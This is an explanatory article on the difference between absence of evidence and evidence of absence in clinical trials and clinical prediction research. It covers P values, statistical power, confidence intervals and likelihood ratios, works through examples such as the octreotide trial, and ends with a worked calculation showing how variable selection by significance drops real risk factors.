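# Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence in Clinical Prediction Studies

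## What is the difference between finding no effect and showing that there is none?

*Absence of evidence* means that no data have yet shown an effect, while *evidence of absence* means that data have ruled the effect out, or at least ruled out any effect large enough to matter. Medical researchers confuse the two mostly when they compare two groups, find no statistically significant difference, and write that there is no difference. The same mistake occurs in clinical prediction research, which builds formulas for estimating a patient's risk of illness or death, because researchers there often use significance tests to decide which facts about a patient belong in the formula.

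The standard medical reference on this distinction is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a short note by the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995). They objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments, because the word suggests that the trial has shown the treatments to be the same, which it usually has not.

### A trial of 100 patients that needed 1,800

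One of their examples was a trial of treatments for variceal bleeding, in which swollen veins in the gullet burst. *Octreotide infusion or emergency sclerotherapy for variceal haemorrhage* (Sung, Yung and colleagues, 1993) compared the drug octreotide with emergency sclerotherapy, in which a doctor injects the veins with a chemical that closes them. Sclerotherapy initially controlled the bleeding in 90% of patients and octreotide in 84%. The difference had a P value of 0.55, and Sung and colleagues concluded that the two treatments were "equally effective".

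A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the treatments were the same and only chance separated the groups. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05. A P value of 0.55 means that a gap of six points or more would turn up in over half of all such trials even if the treatments were equal. The gap may be just as unsurprising if the treatments are unequal, but the P value doesn't measure that. As Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, the calculation assumes that there is no effect, so it cannot show how likely that assumption is to be true.

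Whether the trial could have detected a real difference depends on its *power*, the probability that a study gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. Power rises with the number of patients. The trial's reported calculation called for 1,800 patients, but the researchers recruited 100. Altman and Bland put the resulting power at 5%. A test with a threshold of 0.05 also comes out significant about 5% of the time when there is no difference at all, so this trial was about as likely to give a significant result if the treatments differed by the stated amount as if they did not differ. In either case, the chance of a null finding (a result that is not statistically significant, whatever the size of the estimate) was about 95%.

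A confidence interval shows the same weakness in units a doctor can use. It is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, given the statistical model. More exactly, Hawkins and Samuels (2021) explain in *Use of Confidence Intervals in Interpreting Nonstatistically Significant Results* that a 95% interval contains every value that a test at the 5% level would fail to reject as the null hypothesis. They add that this does not give the interval a 95% probability of containing the truth, though people commonly describe it that way. In the octreotide trial, as Altman and Bland noted, the interval included differences between the cure rates of up to 20 percentage points, or one patient in five.

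The trial's abstract gives the confidence interval as 0 to 19.5 points, which is inconsistent with the reported P value of 0.55, because an interval that just touches zero corresponds to a P value near 0.05. If each group had 50 patients, the published percentages give an interval from about 7 points in favour of octreotide to about 19 points in favour of sclerotherapy, so either treatment could have been clearly better. The abstract also lists hospital deaths, 27% in one group and 20% in the other, among the non-significant differences.

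The octreotide trial leaves open which treatment was better. For fibrinolytic drugs, which dissolve clots after a heart attack, pooling the trials eventually showed a benefit that most of them had not detected individually. Yusuf, Collins and colleagues (1985), in *Intravenous and intracoronary fibrinolytic therapy in acute myocardial infarction*, pooled 24 randomised trials of the drugs given into a vein. The trials had enrolled about 6,000 patients over 25 years, and none had more than 747. According to Altman and Bland, only five of the 24 were statistically significant on their own. The pooled results showed a 22% reduction in the odds of death (P < 0.001). Altman and Bland call this a 22% reduction in mortality, which slightly overstates the effect because the odds are deaths divided by survivors, and the death rate itself fell by somewhat less.

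A rough calculation shows how the same data can produce 19 non-significant trials and a highly significant total. Suppose that 20% of untreated patients die, and that the drug cuts the odds of death by 22%, which lowers the death rate to about 16%. An average trial, with 250 patients split evenly, then has a power of about 12%, so 24 such trials would produce about three significant results. A single trial of 6,000 patients would have a power of about 96%. Anyone who simply counted trials, 19 against five, would have reached the wrong conclusion, even though the combined data showed that the treatment worked. Altman and Bland blame the many non-significant trials for a long delay before doctors appreciated the value of streptokinase, the main drug in the group.

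### How common the mistake is

Statistical power was still a new concept to many researchers in the 1970s, according to the James Lind Library's *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials*. In *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*, Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues (1978) examined whether 71 "negative" trials had enough patients. The risk of missing a true improvement was more than 10% in 67 of the trials if the improvement was 25%, and in 50 if it was 50%. In 34 trials, the 90% confidence interval still included a 50% improvement. They concluded that many treatments labeled "no different from control" had never had a fair test.

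Moher, Dulberg and Wells (1994), in *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*, repeated the exercise on three leading journals for four years between 1975 and 1990. Of 70 trials with null findings and a simple design, 16% had at least 80% power to detect a 25% relative difference between the groups, and 36% had it for a 50% difference. The figures did not consistently improve over the period. (Altman and Bland describe Freiman's 71 trials as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978–9. Moher and colleagues trace them to 20 journals between 1960 and 1977, which fits better with a survey that appeared in September 1978.)

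Moher and colleagues wanted researchers who had not calculated power before a trial to publish a calculation afterwards, at least when the result was null. Hawkins and Samuels argue that power calculations are irrelevant once a study is complete. They have the stronger argument, because power depends on the design and an assumed effect, whereas a confidence interval takes account of what the study found.

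One example is a study of 102 patients who had repeat surgery for thyroid cancer that had persisted or come back, some of whom also received radioactive iodine. The researchers calculated that they had 80% power to detect a 22% difference in second recurrences, and concluded that a difference of less than 22% remained possible. A study with 80% power misses a true difference of exactly that size one time in five, so the calculation did not rule out larger differences, although the researchers' wording suggests it did. The uncertainty is clearer from the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of recurrence over time. It was 1.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 2.98, so the data were compatible with iodine either more than halving the rate or almost tripling it.

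Statisticians have long recommended confidence intervals. Gardner and Altman (1986), in *Confidence intervals rather than P values*, argued that sorting results into significant and non-significant had distracted medicine from estimating the size of effects. Papers now often report intervals without using them to interpret the results. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, examined the abstracts of 50 trials with non-significant primary results, published between 2017 and 2020 in four prominent journals. Forty-eight reported a confidence interval. Yet 28 concluded that the treatments did not differ, another 19 reported only the lack of significance, and one acknowledged that the answer was uncertain. Only four gave any justification for a conclusion of no difference, and one of those four used the interval to do so.

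Some of the 28 conclusions may not be false. The median trial had about 700 participants, so some of the intervals may well have excluded any worthwhile effect. Hemming and colleagues also classed phrases like "did not improve" as claims of no difference, when some authors may have meant less by them. But readers could not have told from the abstracts which cases these were. ORBITA, a trial they discuss in detail, compared a procedure for opening narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure in 230 patients with angina. Patients who had the real procedure gained 16.6 seconds more exercise time, with an interval from 8.9 seconds less to 42.0 seconds more. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which lies well inside that interval, but they still concluded in the abstract that the procedure did no better than placebo.

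### What a clinical prediction model is

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient, called *predictors* or risk factors, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a condition. An *event* is an occurrence of whatever the model predicts, such as a death or a diagnosis. A predictor must be associated with the event but need not cause it. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, an article by infectious-disease doctors, uses earlier hospital stays as a predictor of bloodstream infection with drug-resistant bacteria, and cautions that such a link reflects association rather than causation.

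When the event either happens or does not, researchers commonly use logistic regression. The method first adds up a score for the patient, as *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* sets out:

η = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Each x is the patient's value on one predictor (1 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker, say, or an age in years), and each β is a coefficient, the weight that the predictor carries. The score can be any number, so a second step squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

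probability of the event = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

Researchers estimate the coefficients from patients whose outcomes they know, usually by choosing the values that make those outcomes most probable. They then often test the finished formula on a separate set of patients.

*Construction of a risk prediction model for lung infection after chemotherapy*, for example, presents a formula with nine predictors for patients with lung cancer. Smoking has a coefficient of 1.754. A non-smoker whose other characteristics add up to a score of −2 has a predicted risk of about 12%. The same patient as a smoker would score −0.246, a predicted risk of about 44%.

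Studies usually report such a coefficient as an odds ratio, which is the odds of the event with the risk factor divided by the odds without it. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Raising e to the power of the coefficient gives the odds ratio, which for smoking is 5.8. The risk in the example rose by a factor of less than four, because odds rise faster than risk when an event is common.

The odds ratio for a measurement on a scale describes a one-unit difference, which can make a strong predictor look weak. In *Development and validation of a cardiometabolic multimorbidity prediction model*, which forecasts combined heart and metabolic disease over five years, systolic blood pressure has an odds ratio of 1.019 per millimetre of mercury. For two patients whose pressures differ by 40 millimetres, this compounds to about 2.1, close to the model's odds ratio of 2.08 for having other illnesses.

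### Three situations behind "there is no evidence"

The lung infection model also includes drinking, with an odds ratio of 0.95 and a P value of 0.89. Someone might say that there is no evidence that drinking affects the risk of infection in these patients, after accounting for the other predictors. That statement could describe three different states of knowledge.

There may be no evidence of an effect because nobody has looked for one. If no hospital had recorded whether its patients drank, there would be no evidence that drinking had an effect, but we would still not know whether drinking had one. Altman and Bland recommend that anyone told there is no evidence that A causes B first ask whether there is any information at all. They had in mind public health scares of the time, such as a suggested link between antimony in cot mattresses and sudden infant deaths, and they doubted that a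 lack of clear evidence in such cases was a good enough reason to do nothing.

A study may be too small to show whether an effect exists, as was the case with drinking. The 95% interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 1.96. For the patient with a 12% risk, the data are reasonably compatible with drinking lowering the risk to about 6% or raising it to about 21%. The P value of 0.89 therefore doesn't show that drinking is harmless.

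Finding no effect can also mean that the study was large enough to exclude any effect that matters. Suppose a much bigger study found the same odds ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, and doctors had agreed beforehand to ignore any odds ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. Equivalence testing formalizes this kind of agreement. The drawing shows the real result as A and the imaginary one as B.

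```
    0.5              0.8      1      1.25              2
     |                |       |       |                |
  [-------------------------o-------------------------]   A
                         [--o--]                          B
```

Both intervals include 1, so both results are "not significant". Interval B lies wholly inside the range the doctors had agreed to ignore, so it supports the statement that drinking makes no difference worth acting on. It does not show that the effect is exactly zero, which no study could do. Interval A extends far beyond the range on both sides, so it supports hardly any statement about drinking. Other things being equal, study B would need roughly 65 times as many patients as study A to get its narrower interval.

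Result A has a P value of 0.89, and result B has one of about 0.26. A reader who takes a higher P value as stronger proof of no effect will trust A over B, even though B is the stronger evidence of no effect.

This is why "not significant" joins two unlike results. The test checks only whether the value for no effect lies inside the interval. It takes no notice of what else is in there. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* makes the same complaint: a non-significant P value does not separate an effect that is really absent from data too insensitive to reveal one. (Whether a failure to find something should always count at least a little against it is a further question.)

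Real results do not always fit clearly under A or B. Hemming and Taljaard (2021), in *Why proper understanding of confidence intervals and statistical significance is important*, compare two non-significant trials. One tested N95 respirators. Its main result suggested that they probably brought no benefit, but its interval included increases in risk large enough to matter, so the trial came close to settling the question of benefit but left the question of harm open. The other tested the antiviral combination lopinavir–ritonavir. In a reply to critics, Hemming and Taljaard explained that its data were compatible with anything from a 17.3% lower to a 5.7% higher risk of death. They called that result uncertain and thought it misleading to read small trials like this as suggesting no benefit.

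Some non-significant results still point towards an effect. In *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results*, Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 169 non-significant outcomes from 130 trials using Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a starting assumption about the effect to give the probability that a treatment works. For 26 outcomes (15%), the probability that the new treatment was better than its comparator exceeded 90%. One trial compared the drug blinatumomab with chemotherapy in young people with relapsed leukaemia. The hazard ratio for relapse or death was 0.70, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.03. The difference was not statistically significant, but the reanalysis put the probability that the drug was better at 96%.

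If the treatments had no effect, chance would account for about 13 of the 26 results that passed the 90% mark. The main analysis started from an assumption that favoured no particular effect, and under that assumption such treatments would pass the mark in about 8% of non-significant results. The rest exceed the number expected by chance, but the label "negative" does not distinguish them from the other non-significant results.

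### The four null claims in prediction research

Most of these examples are about treatments, but people who build, test and use prediction models make the same kind of claim in four situations. Researchers conclude that a predictor is irrelevant, and leave it out of the model, when its coefficient is not significant. They say that a new measurement, such as a blood test, adds nothing when a model that includes it does not predict significantly better than the model without it. They claim that a model has no fault when a check for errors in the predicted risks finds nothing significant. For example, *Clinical risk factors to predict prognosis in wake-up stroke patients* reports a "good fit" based on a P value of 0.726. Finally, they conclude that a model brings no benefit when a trial gives it to some doctors and not to others, and their patients fare about the same.

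## How much does a failure to find something count against it?

Failing to find something is evidence against it, as long as the search had some chance of finding it. The evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find the thing if it existed. A null finding from a large study can greatly lower the odds that a risk factor matters, but one from a small study barely changes them.

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" seems to mean that failing to find something doesn't count against it. The slogan was already a century old when Altman and Bland used it as their title. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the wording to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard quoted it in a dispute over whether glaciers had carried foreign boulders to England. A rival had asked why there was no moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier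 leaves at its front. Sheppard replied that a missing moraine would not rule out a glacier, and credited the slogan to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. If the sea had once covered the land, he wrote, it should have left traces "in innumerable localities all over the country", and hardly any had been found. The two arguments are compatible, because it is much easier to miss one moraine than to miss traces that ought to be everywhere.

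### Why a failed search must count for something

Let H be a hypothesis and E a finding that would support it. Before anyone looks, the probability of H is an average of the probability it would have after a successful search and the probability it would have after a failed one, weighted by the chance of each:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E)

P(H) is a weighted average of P(H given E) and P(H given not-E), so if P(H given E) is higher than P(H), P(H given not-E) must be lower.

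Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, uses this argument to defend the opposite slogan in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. His main example is Earl Warren, the future governor of California, who spoke at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans in February 1942. When told that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he thought saboteurs were waiting to strike together. Although a secret network might lie low, an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no network, so it made a network less probable. To be consistent, Warren would have had to treat an act of sabotage as evidence against a network.

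Absence of evidence is evidence of absence only under certain conditions, although Yudkowsky says it "always" is. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives three: the hypothesis must not already be certain, the evidence must be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the reasoner must take account of everything else they know. Finding no bear tracks around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend staying there always covers up the tracks.

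The argument also works only if someone has looked. A person who never goes outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear came by, so they learn nothing from seeing none.

### The weight of a non-significant result

The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size. For the size we need a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Held, Balabdaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs*, give the ratio for a non-significant result:

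likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − significance level)

The top line is the probability of a null finding if there is an effect of the assumed size, and the bottom line is its probability if there is no effect. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the more the result counts against the effect. To update a belief, multiply the odds of the effect before the study by the ratio. (A probability of 80% is odds of 80 to 20, or 4.)

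With the usual significance level of 5%, the results are as follows.

| Power | Likelihood ratio of a null finding | A 50% probability falls to | An 80% probability falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 46% | 77% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% | 68% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | 17% |

In the 50% column, 500 of every 1,000 candidate predictors tested have an effect of the assumed size and 500 have none. With 20% power, researchers miss 400 of the real effects and correctly get null findings for 475 of the 500 with no effect. That makes 875 null findings, and 400 of them (46%) concern predictors that do have the effect. With 80% power, researchers miss only 100 real effects, so the share falls to 100 out of 575, or 17%.

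The last column better fits a well-known risk factor. Suppose that earlier research has made doctors 80% sure that smoking raises the risk of some complication by a given amount. A null finding from a study with 20% power should leave them 77% sure. After a null finding from a study with 80% power, they should still think this effect nearly as likely as not. If the power is only 5%, as in the octreotide trial, the ratio is exactly 1 and a null finding should not change anyone's mind.

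The slogan and the proof can both seem right when studies are small. With an even prior and 20% power, a study has a one in eight chance of a significant result, which would raise the probability of the effect by 30 points, to 80%. It has a seven in eight chance of a null finding, which would lower the probability by about 4 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel exactly, as they must. Someone who reads mostly small studies will see many of these 4-point falls, and will not be far wrong to treat each one as no evidence.

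Prior beliefs differ between kinds of research, so the same null finding can justify different conclusions. In *Null results in clinical trials*, Ciampi and Till (1980) used the inverse of the same ratio to study trials of new treatments. They reasoned that if experts already thought a new treatment was probably better, withholding it from half of the patients would be unethical. Acceptable trials therefore tend to test treatments that will probably turn out no better, and Ciampi and Till suggested a limit of 20% on the prior probability of a real difference. With 80% power, a null finding would reduce that 20% to 5%. A doctor could then be fairly confident that the treatment did not have the assumed effect, though much of that confidence would predate the trial. With established risk factors, a real effect is usually probable before the study begins.

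All these figures concern an effect of one assumed size. A null finding is much weaker evidence against the claim that there is *some* effect, because that claim includes effects so small that the study would almost never detect them. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) judges a broad hypothesis by whichever version of it fits the data best. By that method, a null finding at the 5% level has a ratio of 0.95 against an effect of any size, whereas a significant result has a ratio of 20 in favour of one.

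A null result from a large enough study can rule out all but the smallest effects. *On Statistical Non-Significance* (2018) shows that as a study grows without limit, its power to detect any fixed effect approaches 100%, so a null result leaves nearly all of the probability on effects very close to zero. Because almost any real effect would then produce a significant result, a significant result is less informative than a null one, at least for someone who never thought the effect was likely to be exactly zero.

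### A null study as a negative diagnostic test

Lewis and Viele (2023), in *Revisiting the Analogy Between Clinical Trials and Diagnostic Tests*, treat a negative trial as a negative test for whether the treatment works. Power corresponds to a test's sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive. The significance level corresponds to the share of healthy people who test positive.

A study with 20% power is like a test that misses four out of five people who have the disease. A positive result would still be worth following up, because false alarms are rare. But a negative result would not justify telling a patient with typical symptoms that they were healthy.

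Doctors also have a rough scale for how much a negative result should count. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* inverts the likelihood ratio and calls the result excluding power. Values from 2 to 5 indicate a small change in the probability of disease, values from 5 to 10 a moderate change, and values above 10 a large one. A null finding from a study with 80% power has an excluding power of 4.75, which is in the "small" band. The figure rises to 9.5 at 90% power and 19 at 95%. At 50% power it is 1.9, just below the bottom of the scale, and at 20% it is 1.2. Methodologists often recommend a minimum of 80% power, so a null finding from a typical well-planned study counts against an effect about as much as a negative result from a mediocre test counts against a disease.

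The analogy is imperfect because researchers can measure a test's sensitivity in people known to have the disease, but they calculate a study's power from an assumed effect size, which is often optimistic. *A new look at p values for randomised clinical trials* (Zwet et al., 2023) examined the main results of 23,551 trials and estimated that the great majority had much less power to detect the true effects of treatments than the 80% or 90% that trials state for the assumed effects. When a paper reports 80% power, the 0.21 in the table applies to the effect that the investigators assumed. For a smaller, more realistic effect, the ratio may be closer to 0.84.

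### What the exact estimate adds

The table uses only the verdict "not significant" and discards the estimate. An estimate close to zero is much stronger evidence of no effect than one that barely missed significance, yet the table gives both the same weight.

A more exact ratio is easy to calculate if chance errors follow the usual bell curve. Let z be the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how far estimates typically stray by chance. Let A be the value that z would have, on average, if the effect were of the assumed size. Then:

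likelihood ratio = e^(zA − A²/2)

A study with 80% power at the 5% level has an A of about 2.8. These are three results it might produce, all of them non-significant:

| Estimate | P value | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | 50 to 1 against the assumed effect |
| Half the assumed effect | 0.16 | Even |
| Two-thirds of the assumed effect | 0.06 | Nearly 4 to 1 in favour of it |

If we knew only that these results were non-significant, we would count each of them as 4.75 to 1 against the effect. So a non-significant result can be ten times stronger evidence against an effect than we would infer from its non-significance alone, and it can also be evidence *for* the effect. The estimate can make less difference in a small study. With 20% power, even an estimate of exactly zero is less than 2 to 1 against the effect.

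In *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023) calculated likelihood ratios for 169 non-significant main trial results from 2021. For about half (52.1%), the ratio was more than 100 to 1 in favour of no effect over the effect that the investigators had specified in advance. Many of these null findings were therefore strong evidence, which qualifies the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The P values were a poor guide to which findings were strong evidence, since their correlation with the likelihood ratios was only 0.16.

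But the comparison was again with the effect specified in advance. If investigators tend to assume effects that are too large, as the figures from Zwet and colleagues suggest, a ratio of 100 to 1 may show only that the treatment does less than they hoped, and it could still do enough to be worthwhile.

### Adding up several studies

Likelihood ratios from independent studies multiply, so researchers can weigh a mixture of significant and null findings. Lakens and Etz (2017), in *Too True to be Bad*, imagine six studies with 80% power, three significant and three not. Each significant result favours the effect by 16 to 1, while each null finding counts against it by only 4.75 to 1, so together the six studies favour the effect by 38 to 1. This calculation works only if researchers keep to the 5% level. If they try several analyses and report whichever is significant, the significant results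 become much weaker evidence.

Researchers have used this method on clinical risk factors. *Clinical Outcome Following Concussion Among College Athletes* reviews whether athletes with a previous concussion recover worse from the next one. The studies did not report poolable effect sizes, so the reviewers counted how many found a significant effect and calculated a likelihood ratio from the count. The calculation requires choosing a value for power, such as 80%.

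The power assumed for the studies can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one study out of five finds a significant link between a risk factor and an outcome. If all five had 80% power, the results are 32 to 1 against the link. If they had 20% power, the same results are 2 to 1 in favour of it, because five such studies would produce about one significant result if the link were real and usually none if it weren't. Anyone using this method on small studies should repeat it with a low value for power before concluding that a risk factor doesn't matter. If the studies report their estimates, pooling them is better still.

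### Is absence of evidence objective evidence?

The philosopher Elliott Sober applied the same reasoning to fossils, using the law of likelihood. This law holds that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. We are more likely to find a fossil of an intermediate form if two species share an ancestor than if they don't. Failing to find one therefore counts against common ancestry, but only weakly, because fossils form so rarely that the failure was likely either way.

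Suppose an expedition has a 2% chance of finding an intermediate fossil if the species share an ancestor and a 0.1% chance if they do not. Finding one would favour common ancestry by 20 to 1. Failing to find one gives a ratio of 0.98 to 0.999, or about 0.98, which barely counts against common ancestry. On Sober's reading, the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false but close enough to the truth in cases like this. Brewer quotes him as saying that when something makes a small difference, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference".

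Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, objects that this reading contradicts the slogan's own words, and suggests that the slogan instead means absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. Evidence is objective, in this sense, to the extent that scientists can agree on the probabilities that determine its strength. The probability of finding no fossil of an animal that did exist depends on where it lived, whether any of its remains fossilized, and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists will disagree about all of these, so they will also disagree about how much the failure to find a fossil counts.

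Strevens argues that finding the fossil is less subjective evidence than failing to find it, even though both probabilities depend on the same guesses about fossilisation and discovery. If the animal never existed, nobody could find its fossil, so a find shows that it did exist, whatever anyone had guessed. When the question is common ancestry, the guesses appear in both the top and the bottom of the likelihood ratio, and they cancel if a form that once existed has the same chance of leaving a fossil that someone finds under both hypotheses. After a failed search they don't cancel, because the form may never have existed, may have left no fossil, or may have left one that the expedition missed.

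This explains well why people argue more about failed searches than successful ones. But it also implies that no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence that something does not exist, unless it covers every possible place. Strevens calls this "rather extreme", says the aim was to interpret the slogan, not to defend it, and admits the view may go a little too far.

People who can't agree on a number can often agree on a range. If some experts think a study had 50% power and others think it had 80%, they can all accept that its null finding has a likelihood ratio between 0.21 and 0.53. Strevens therefore goes too far in holding that agreement about the direction of the evidence is worthless without agreement about its degree. These experts agree about the degree within limits, and that may be enough to act on.

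It is also easier to judge how much a null finding counts in a clinical study than in a fossil hunt, because a statistician can calculate the study's power to detect an effect of a stated size. The calculation uses the number of patients, how common the event is and a few other quantities, most of which can be checked against the data. It still depends on background assumptions. If hospitals often record smokers as non-smokers, for instance, the real power to detect an effect of smoking is lower than calculated. Even so, a null finding can be fairly objective evidence against an effect of a stated size. People can still dispute which size to state, because that is a medical judgment about how large an effect must be to matter.

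### The argument from ignorance

Since John Locke, philosophers have called the *argument from ignorance* a fallacy. It is the argument that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. A standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But scientists often use arguments of a very similar form, such as that a drug is safe because no trial has found side effects.

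Oaksford and Hahn (2004) conclude in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are weak rather than invalid, and that their strength depends on their content. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) explain in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that the ghost argument is weak because we doubt that our tests could detect a ghost and because we already thought ghosts improbable. The drug argument can be strong if the trials would probably have revealed a toxic effect. The strength of both arguments depends on the prior probability and the chance of detection, which are the quantities in the table above.

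The same approach explains why positive evidence usually persuades people more. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) shows that if a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true before an informative test, a positive result is more trustworthy than a negative one whenever the test is better at clearing healthy people than at detecting ill ones. Most significance tests meet the equivalent condition. With 80% power, a 5% significance level and the same 50% starting probability, a significant result is right 94% of the time and a null result 83% of the time.

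Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, and asked them to rate how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, so these participants found negative arguments only slightly less convincing and did not dismiss them as fallacies. The reliability of the source made a much larger difference, with averages of 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones.

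The ghost argument is also peculiar because it infers that something exists from a lack of evidence *against* it. Hahn and colleagues argue that even this can be reasonable if the source of information is complete enough. If a colleague called Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming" to a picnic, that is weak evidence that he is coming when nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but strong evidence when everyone has. Similarly, passengers can infer that a train does not stop at a station missing from its timetable.

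### Missing rocks and the start of plate tectonics

Brewer objects to the whole probabilistic approach, arguing that it does not fit what geologists do. Brewer's example is the debate over when plate tectonics began, in which proposed dates differ by billions of years. Blueschist, a rock that many geologists think forms only when one plate slides beneath another, is absent from the record before the Neoproterozoic, which began about a billion years ago. Two other kinds of rock associated with moving plates are also absent or almost absent before then. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the modern episode of plate tectonics began in the Neoproterozoic. Others reply that older rocks may have eroded, or that the hotter early Earth destroyed them.

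According to Brewer, evidence this old is never very likely to survive, so on the probabilistic view its absence should count for almost nothing. Yet geologists like Stern treat the absence as important. Brewer thinks they are right to, because provisionally accepting it as real leads them to investigate useful questions, such as whether erosion destroys all of these rocks at the same rate. Brewer calls this the Pragmatic View.

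Stern's own arguments suggest that the probabilistic view handles the case well enough. First, the abundances of the three kinds of rock rise and fall together over time, which they would not do if erosion had destroyed most of the record, because the three should erode differently. Second, evidence of plate movement survives from about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago, so it should also have survived from the time in between. Both are reasons to think that the rocks would still be there if plates had been moving, so Stern is in effect arguing that the search had high power. Critics who suggest other ways the rocks could have been destroyed are arguing that it had low power. If geologists thought that the chance of survival made no difference to the strength of the evidence, they would have no reason to argue about it.

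Brewer is right that an unexpected absence is worth investigating even when it is weak evidence, but a reason to investigate a hypothesis is different from a reason to believe it. In a clinical study, a null finding for a well-known risk factor is a good reason to check whether there were too few events or whether hospitals recorded the factor badly. Leaving the factor out of a prediction model, however, treats the null finding as true. With the 80% prior and 20% power in the table, the researchers would discard a predictor that still had a 77% chance of having the effect they were looking for.

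## What goes wrong when risk factors are dropped for not being significant?

When researchers drop a risk factor from a prediction model, the model gives the same prediction to patients who have the factor and to otherwise identical patients who don't. That would be right if the factor had no effect. But researchers often drop a factor only because its P value was above 0.05, and in a small study most real risk factors of moderate strength have P values that high. The factors that do reach significance tend to look stronger than they are, and another sample of patients would often have produced a different set of significant factors.

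### How researchers choose predictors by P value

Most studies begin with more *candidate predictors* (those researchers consider before selecting any) than anyone wants in the final formula. Hospital records might supply thirty facts about each patient, but few doctors would enter thirty numbers to get one risk estimate. *Five myths about variable selection* (Heinze and Dunkler, 2017) describes two popular ways to shorten the list.

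In *univariable screening*, researchers test each candidate risk factor alone, discard those that are not significant, and build the formula from the rest. To test smoking, for instance, they compare how often smokers and non-smokers had the event, ignoring everything else about them.

In *backward elimination*, researchers start with a formula that contains all the candidate predictors and estimate their coefficients together. They remove the predictor with the highest P value, re-estimate the remaining coefficients, and repeat until every predictor left is significant. Each coefficient depends on which other predictors are in the formula, so the coefficients change at each step. Removing one predictor can therefore make another lose significance, and researchers will then remove that one too.

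Some studies use both. *Development and validation of a nutritional risk prediction model*, a study of 451 hospital patients with ulcerative colitis, screened the candidates one at a time and then ran a backward elimination. It reports that "no associations were found" with smoking, alcohol use and seven other factors, because each had a P value above 0.05. (The next paragraph lists smoking and alcohol use among the factors that passed the screen, so it is unclear what happened to them.)

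Heinze and Dunkler's main objection is that when researchers drop a predictor from the formula, they set its coefficient to exactly zero (an odds ratio of exactly 1), "even if the likeliest value for it, given the data, is different".

*A machine learning-based predictive model for postoperative pulmonary complications in lung cancer* contains a typical case. Tested alone, coronary heart disease had an odds ratio of 1.30 for lung complications after surgery (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 3.02, P = 0.543), and the researchers left it out of the next stage of the analysis. Leaving it out amounts to assuming an odds ratio of 1.00, although the data were compatible with anything from a near halving of the odds to a tripling. Judging by the width of the interval, a study like this would have had only about a 36% chance of finding heart disease significant if it had truly doubled the odds.

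### A factor that doubles the odds, in 200 patients

An imaginary study shows how often a real risk factor fails the test. Suppose that researchers have records of 200 patients, 20 of whom had the event, and that 20% of patients have a risk factor that truly doubles the odds. On average, the patients would divide like this:

| | Event | No event | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the factor (40 patients) | 6.3 | 33.7 | 16% |
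| Without the factor (160 patients) | 13.7 | 146.3 | 9% |

The precision of the estimate depends on all four counts, and mostly on the smallest. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the odds ratio, and its standard error is approximately

√(1/6.3 + 1/33.7 + 1/13.7 + 1/146.3) ≈ 0.52

The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the true effect is about 1.34 standard errors from zero. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. About 27% of studies will get an estimate that far from zero, so roughly three in four will drop the factor.

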